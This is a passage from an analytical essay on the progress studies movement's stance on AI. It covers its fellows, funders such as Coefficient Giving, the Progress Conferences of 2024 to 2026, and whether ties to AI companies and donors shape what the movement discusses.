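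The fellows who do write about AI disagree. Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and led teams that tested models for dangerous capabilities. He now writes about avoiding AI catastrophes. Aaron Fried, from the 2026 cohort, writes about AI as an aid to creativity and wants people to remain free to build and use it. Robert Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious and co-founded an AI nonprofit with another fellow, Rosie Campbell. Ball opposes a ban on superintelligence.

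Two of the 2026 fellows work on cooperation between the United States and China on AI. This matters a great deal to the argument about pausing, because many opponents of a slowdown assume such cooperation is out of reach. Sophie Kim studies the conditions under which the two countries might cooperate. An anonymous fellow, under the name Inferential Gap, writes about how they could deal with shared risks, after spending most of a career in China's AI sector.

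### Grants

Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme, has funded some alignment work, but it funds work in many fields. At least three Roots of Progress fellows have received its grants: Sam Enright, who works on innovation policy in Ireland; Hiya Jain, who writes about the history of science; and Alex Araki, who used to develop drugs. None of them writes mainly about AI.

The largest source of money for the movement's causes is the Abundance and Growth Fund. Open Philanthropy launched it in 2025 and planned to spend at least $120 million over three years on speeding up growth and science and lowering the cost of living. Half of this came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other private donors matched that amount, and Patrick Collison also contributed.

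Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving later in 2025, treats AI risk as a separate programme from its growth fund. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, it reported spending roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. That spending, on one part of its AI safety work, equals more than half of the growth fund's minimum annual budget of $40 million.

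The two programmes have become less separate. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, has joined Coefficient Giving to oversee both its work on American AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund. Mousa, who wrote the radiology article, leads its grants on AI, global health and growth, and was a Roots of Progress fellow in 2026.

There is a good case for putting one person in charge of both, since a funder could otherwise waste money by unknowingly paying one group to speed up data centres and another to block them. But an organisation that wants money for housing reform might hesitate to criticise the AI policies of the person who oversees its grant.

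### The Progress Conferences

The institute has held a conference every October since 2024 at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California. About 200 people came to the first one. Scott Alexander, who had criticised Cowen's essay on AI the year before, wrote in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* (2024) that everyone there seemed to be talking about AI, though he admitted that he might have been drawn to those conversations.

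Alexander had expected accelerationists, but found the mood "more subdued". Most of the people he talked to were worried about safety and understood the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself, but most of them also continued to "awkwardly support AI anyway, out of some generic loyalty to Progress". He joked that they thought AI might threaten humanity within ten years, and that if everyone fought hard, they could bring that down to five. He admitted to a little of the same impulse.

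If Alexander's impression was right, many people in the movement accepted much of the argument that AI is dangerous but supported it anyway. Cowen, by contrast, thinks every particular story of catastrophe is unlikely. The position Alexander described would be harder to defend than Cowen's, because loyalty to progress in general is no reason to support a technology that one expects to end progress.

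He also attended a session on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. He learned that AI companies could not have escaped the bill by leaving California, since a state can regulate any company that does business in it. The participants disagreed about how the legislature worked, but they all respected Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, including people whose careers centred on stopping him. Two years later the institute listed Wiener as a speaker.

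The second conference, held from 16 to 19 October 2025, had over 350 attendees and sold out four months in advance. One of its four tracks was called "AI Protopia". "Protopia" usually means a world that gets a little better each year, rather than a perfect one. According to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025*, the track was about how AI can improve the world and how not to mess up its deployment.

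The Roots of Progress Institute's *AI Protopia* collects seven recorded talks:

| Talk or panel | Subject |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, interviewed by Cowen | GPT-6, profit margins in food, health care and housing, conspiracy theories |
| Emmett Shear of Softmax | Why modern systems have become too complex |
| Nico Perrino of FIRE, a free-speech group | How the First Amendment will affect AI |
| Ball with three panellists | AI in government |
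| Eric Gilliam's panel | What holds back AI in science |
| Jay Baxter of X | Community Notes and what might follow it |
| Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz | How to start a frontier AI lab |

Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the seven is about catastrophic risk, though speakers may well have mentioned it. That is partly by design, since the track was meant to be about benefits. But knowing how "to not mess up" the deployment of advanced AI surely includes knowing how to keep it under control.

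Ball also wrote an essay for a special issue of the online magazine Big Think that came out of the conference. He describes how American courts handled the early railways, whose trains kept hitting farm animals. Precedent suggested that the railway companies should build fences, but courts in the northern states left this to the neighbouring landowners because the country needed railways quickly. Ball asks whether the common law can strike a similar balance for AI.

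The example can also support stricter liability. Judges helped the railways grow by moving the cost of accidents onto other people, whereas the compensation laws in Crawford's history of factories later did the reverse.

People who attended in 2025 came away with different impressions. Arun Rao, who talked to about 80 of the guests, reported in *Inside the Minds Building the Future* that almost everyone in the field expected human-level AI within two to ten years. A few of them discussed how to align a superintelligence with human values, a subject Rao works on himself. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira noticed a "fierce and generalized techno-optimism". Corin Wagen, who runs a chemistry software company, was surprised by how optimistic the typical guest was about AI in science.

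The organisers planned the October 2026 conference for about 400 guests, with three tracks. "AI & Robotics" covered driverless cars, delivery drones and AI for mathematics. "Security & Resilience" included AI safety alongside pandemics, cryptography and supply chains. The institute says in *Progress Conference 2026* that people achieve safety "through the accumulation and combination of incremental solutions", the same argument Crawford makes in his essay on city fires. The institute announced the "Security & Resilience" track on 20 April, before AI companies disclosed that summer's break-ins, so those incidents can't explain why AI safety got a more prominent place.

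The institute's 2025 invitation welcomed people whether they identified as "e/acc or EA". The 2026 version mentions neither camp and says that guests share a belief in human agency and in humanism as a standard of value. The founders of e/acc are post-humanists and could not agree to that, but most people who use the label probably could.

### Do ties to AI companies colour the movement's view?

One reader's entire comment on the Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2025* was "Altman? Seriously??" People who make such remarks suspect that a movement with so many friends and donors in the technology industry will find reasons to let the industry do as it likes.

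Some of the ties are close. Collison's company, Stripe, owns Works in Progress, and he has invested in Mechanize. The 2026 conference held its opening reception at Stripe's offices. Midha's talk on starting an AI lab drew on companies he had invested in. Santi Ruiz spoke at the 2025 conference as a member of the Institute for Progress, and the 2026 programme lists him under Anthropic. People who hope to work for AI companies, or to get money from their founders, have a reason not to offend them.

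Sponsors could also have some influence on the conference. A sponsor can pay for a whole track of talks, and sponsorships cost between $5,000 and $150,000, compared with $700 for a regular ticket. *PC26 Sponsorship Opportunities* offers sponsors exposure to more than 400 "thoughtful, influential people".

But the companies that build AI don't seem to be paying for much of this. None is among the ten early sponsors of the 2025 conference or the 14 early sponsors of the 2026 conference. Others may have joined later, though, and a sponsor such as the trading firm Jane Street can profit from AI without building it. The early sponsors in 2025 included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which issued its call for a ban on superintelligence three days after the conference ended.

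AI companies also supply few of the speakers. Going by the affiliations in the 2025 programme, four of the 62 speakers worked for AI developers (two at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind and one at Softmax) and two for Andreessen Horowitz. The Institute for Progress alone had five. Of the first 27 speakers announced for 2026, two were from AI developers, or three counting the co-head of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Counting all speakers equally understates the attention Altman got as the main attraction of 2025.

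Donors who made their money in technology also fund both sides of the argument. Moskovitz's foundation supports both AI safety research and the growth fund. It has also funded the Institute for Progress and Crawford's institute, although Crawford and the Institute for Progress disagree about tracking AI chips. This mix of views suggests that the donors are not buying opinions. Coefficient Giving is also becoming less dependent on one family. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it reports directing over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before.

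You can't tell what someone is likely to want from their ties to an AI company, since Amodei and Andreessen both have such ties and disagree. The movement's dislike of regulators also predates its interest in AI.

Money probably affects which subjects people discuss more than what they say about them. A donor can give a fellowship or a stage to a writer who already likes technology, without paying anyone to change their views, while a sceptical writer has to find an audience elsewhere. This influence is hard to detect because a conference programme shows who spoke but not who might have been invited instead. The 2025 AI track is consistent with this influence, but also with an honest decision to hold one conference about the benefits.

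These counts can't establish what people in the movement believe. Someone whose biography doesn't mention AI may still worry about it a great deal, and someone who gives a talk on AI in government may want strict controls. Alexander and Rao reported on the people they happened to meet, and both are unusually interested in AI.

A survey of randomly chosen guests would be much better evidence. The organisers already ask guests to rate the conference, and the average in 2025 was 9.3 out of 10, according to the Roots of Progress Institute. They could add an anonymous question about whether AI development should speed up, continue as it is or slow down. Answers from 100 randomly chosen guests out of 350 would usually come within about eight percentage points of the result for all of them. But guests attend by invitation, so even a perfect survey could miss readers and writers who have drifted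 away from the movement because of its views on AI.
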